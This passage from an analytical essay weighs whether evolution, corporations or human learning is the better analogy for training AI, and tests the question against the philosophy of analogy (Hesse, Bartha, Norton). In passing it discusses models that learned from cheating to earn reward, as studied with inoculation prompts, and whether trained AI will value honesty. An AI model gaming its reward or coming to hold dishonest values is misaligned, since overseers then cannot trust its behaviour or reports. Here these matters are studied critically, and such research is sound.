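Buckman's four puzzles are only apparent exceptions to this, because they concern how much experience a process needs, how fast it works and what it loses. These are horizontal similarities in Hesse's sense, and two processes can share them for different reasons. A reader of Buckman's essay joked, for example, that our ancestors catastrophically forgot how to breathe underwater after an early fish called Tiktaalik left the sea. But a lineage can lose an ability over many generations because the ability no longer helps survival,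 while a network can lose one within hours because training on a new task changes weights that the old task also used. Evolution therefore gives little guidance on how to prevent forgetting in a network.

Buckman also points out a weakness in his pairing. Language models have more parameters than the human genome has room for, and a model at the start of a conversation contains far more knowledge than a newborn has. A model with 405 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes, over a thousand times the genome's 750 megabytes. One reader replied that the essential part of such a model is probably much smaller. Even so, a newborn cannot speak any language, so what Buckman calls evolution must include a great deal that people learn during their lives.

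In people, genes supply the basic rewards, and learning by prediction comes afterwards. A critic of Pope who favours a pairing like Buckman's admits that models reverse this order, because they learn by prediction in the phase matched with evolution. Facts about the world then get mixed up with whatever works as the model's drives, and the critic expects this to make things harder.

The choice also depends on how much of human thought is learned within a lifetime, which is unsettled. Byrnes thinks evolution mostly produced a learning algorithm, which would make a lifetime of learning the natural match for training. The psychologist Steven Pinker and others give learning within a lifetime a smaller role, and Byrnes suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares lean toward this view. If most of human thought is encoded in the genes, evolution played more of the role that gradient descent plays in AI.

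Turner's argument is better for conclusions about values, since it at least compares causes. But Charlie Steiner, another respondent to CuriousApe11, notes that future systems may do much more meta-learning, in which training produces a system that is good at learning. If they do, evolution might become the better match for gradient descent.

### The only known case

Yudkowsky's main reply, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, is that human evolution is "our one data point" for an outer process that produced a general intelligence. He expects readers to object that gradient descent has less of an information bottleneck than the genome. He thinks they give too little weight to the only case that produced a general intelligence and a great deal to cases that never did.

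Turner answers that evolution is not the only case in which a training signal has produced values that differ from it. Human reward circuits have produced billions of people who value something other than reward. A child also grows from near ignorance into a generally intelligent adult, so a lifetime seems to include the step that Yudkowsky considers unique. Defenders of the evolution analogy can reply that natural selection had already made the child's brain capable of this. That is true, but developers also choose an architecture before gradient descent begins.

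However, a billion childhoods all involve much the same brain and innate drives, so they are not independent tests. They show how reliably one kind of learner responds to its rewards, but they provide much less evidence about a learner with a different design. Neither the single case of evolution nor these many similar childhoods support a precise probability for AI.

Pope goes further than preferring a lifetime of learning as the match for gradient descent. If people understand the mechanism behind the human leap in ability, and AI development lacks it, he sees no reason to mention evolution when forecasting how fast AI will develop, even as an illustration. *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, since their mechanisms rarely apply directly to AI. The objection is partly too broad, because Pope's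 sentence is only about rates of development. But an illustration needs less similarity to AI than a prediction does. Contraception can still illustrate how a motive can persist without its original effect, even if the causes of the human leap are missing from AI.

### The same cause at three levels of detail

Both sides appeal to causes but disagree about whether the causes are alike, largely because they describe them differently. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares make two true statements about natural selection and gradient descent. They write that both "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior", and that the two processes are importantly different because the genome is small.

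The claim that an error signal changes the learner can likewise be stated in more or less detail. The table records a judgment on whether the cause, as described, operates in both the source and training.

| Description of the cause | Evolution | Corporations | Human learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| coarse: results change the learner, so conduct that did well becomes more common | causal | causal | causal |
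| medium: each part of the learner changes according to feedback on its own contribution | neither | provisionally causal, where a firm assesses each person's work | provisionally causal |
| fine: each connection changes in proportion to a slope calculated backwards through later connections | neither | neither | neither, on present evidence |

A population of finches, a bank and a child all fit the coarse description. Longer beaks spread if they help finches survive, the bank stops offering a type of loan that loses money, and the child stops touching the stove after being burned.

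The medium description excludes evolution, because nothing in evolution gives each gene its own correction. An antelope with excellent eyesight may die young of an infection, and its genes for good eyesight are then lost along with its poor resistance. Genes for good eyesight can still spread over many generations, because antelopes that have them do better on average. By contrast, a bank can tell a loan officer which loans went bad, and in the mouse experiment, dendrites received signals that depended on each neuron's contribution.

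Nobody has found the fine mechanism, backpropagation, in any of the three sources.

On the medium description, human learning is therefore closer to training than evolution is, but on the coarse description it is not. Anyone who prefers one analogy can choose the level of detail that favours it.

### Can a rule fix the level?

One reasonable rule is to use the coarsest description from which the conclusion follows. The coarse description is enough to conclude that successful conduct spreads, whatever its motive. The medium description is needed to conclude that a learner will improve faster when each part gets its own feedback. The fine description matters for predicting whether correcting one expectation will damage another, as in the example of the bear and the salmon.

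The experiments on language models fit this rule. The same coarse description fits both evolution strategies and GRPO, but no one could have predicted their different side effects from it.

Without such a rule, almost anything can serve as a source. Another respondent to CuriousApe11 prefers to compare gradient descent with the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims in a fairly straight line when it senses plenty of food and tumbles in random directions when it doesn't. This takes it towards food, much as gradient descent moves towards a lower loss. But studying the bacterium wouldn't help anyone predict whether an AI model will be honest.

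The rule is hardest to apply to values, because nobody knows which details they depend on. Rewarding a child for telling the truth may be enough to make the child value honesty, or it may work only if the child also has an innate wish for approval. The coarse description would be enough in the first case, but in the second it would leave out a necessary cause.

Researchers can test this by changing one detail and keeping the rest the same, as Jose and Stastny did with inoculation prompts. The prompts changed what models learned from cheating, although cheating earned reward either way. So knowing only how those models behaved and what was rewarded was not enough to predict what they would become. This counts against using evolution, corporations or human learning to predict an AI's values when the analogy compares only behavior and reward.

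### Essential for which conclusion?

Hesse's third requirement rules out an analogy if the target lacks an essential property of the source. The philosopher Paul Bartha, writing in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that what counts as essential should depend on the conclusion. Among rectangles with a perimeter of 12, the square has the largest area, 9, while a 2 by 4 rectangle has an area of 8. This suggests that a cube has the largest volume among boxes with the same surface area. With a surface area of 24, a cube has a volume of 8, and a 1 by 2 by 3⅓ box has a volume of about 6.7. The extra dimension would matter for a conclusion about the number of corners, but it does not undermine this guess about volume.

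The size of the genome shows why Bartha's point matters here. Critics of the evolution analogy treat it as an essential difference that makes AI easier to align. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same difference to argue that AI is less likely to become honest or friendly. They argue that a small genome has no room for a complete guide to lying, so it was sometimes simpler for natural selection to produce people who really care about honesty. Gradient descent can store a huge number of conversational patterns, so it needs this shortcut less. This is a guess about why people became honest. If it is right, the genome's size undermines an inference from human honesty to AI honesty, but it doesn't affect the weak conclusion that selecting for X need not produce something that wants X.

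Bartha's criticism would therefore rule out a single verdict on each analogy, whether with evolution, corporations or human learning. A company's human staff are essential to the argument that societies can live with superintelligent AI, but not to the finding that divided work can leave nobody responsible. Innate social drives are essential to an inference about kindness, but not to the conclusion that a learner can value things that accompanied its reward. The five-step test already allows for this because it assesses one conclusion at a time.

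Bartha would also change the classes. His theory accepts logical, functional and statistical links as well as causal ones, so the weak conclusion about evolution would no longer need a separate non-causal class. He would not ask whether evolution or a lifetime of learning is the closer source overall.

A defender of Hesse can reply that she suggested a property is essential if it is causally close to the known similarities. If we list only the similarities relevant to a given conclusion, then which properties are essential will depend on the conclusion. This is a sensible repair to the requirement, though Hesse did not state it in that form. It doesn't settle the hardest disputes, because people who disagree about what causes human honesty will also disagree about which similarities are relevant.

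### Facts instead of a scheme

John Norton's criticism is more radical. He thinks that particular facts about the source and the target justify an analogical inference, and that no general scheme can. Bartha (2020), in *Norton’s material theory of analogy*, illustrates this with Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. Through his telescope, Galileo saw points of light just beyond the edge of the sunlit area. He inferred that they were mountain peaks, because on earth the rising sun lights peaks before the plains below. The inference works because straight rays of sunlight cast shadows the same way in both places. Other similarities between the earth and the moon would not strengthen it.

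Norton would replace the verdicts on the three analogies with factual claims and the evidence for them:

- **Evolution:** a score that depends only on conduct cannot distinguish two motives that lead to the same conduct. This is true of any such score, so human evolution only illustrates it.
- **Corporations:** when several agents share a job, each may check less of the whole. The experiments on AI teams support this for some models and tasks.
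- **Human learning:** reward strengthens the processes that led to it. This supports a conclusion about what a system can come to value, but not about whether it will be kind.

Whether training is really evolution or a lifetime of learning would then matter little, because the same fact can cover both. Norton would also reject confident conclusions about an AI's values where nobody has established such a fact. One of Bartha's examples shows what such a fact might look like. If six properties, such as age, make and mileage, determine what somebody would pay for a used car, we can infer a car's value from that of any other car that matches it in all six. Nobody has a comparable list of the properties that determine a learner's values.

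A defender of Hesse can accept all this and still find her categories useful. Bartha points out that neither he nor Hesse meant to provide a strict logic of analogy, and that Norton's theory doesn't help us find the relevant fact. One way to look for that fact is to ask what links the properties on each side of the analogy.

Researchers also often need an analogy before they know the fact that would justify it. In the nineteenth century, some physicists guessed that atoms produce lines of particular colours much as a tuning fork produces particular notes, and looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. They had no independent evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks, so on Norton's account nothing justified the inference. Bartha thinks it was still reasonable to take the idea seriously. It failed, and quantum mechanics later explained the lines differently.

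The provisional verdicts on AI have the same status. According to Bartha, a good analogy shows that a conclusion is worth investigating, not that it is probable. The analogies therefore justify testing whether an AI system comes to value what accompanied its reward, but they don't justify near certainty that its values will be alien or confidence that they will be human.
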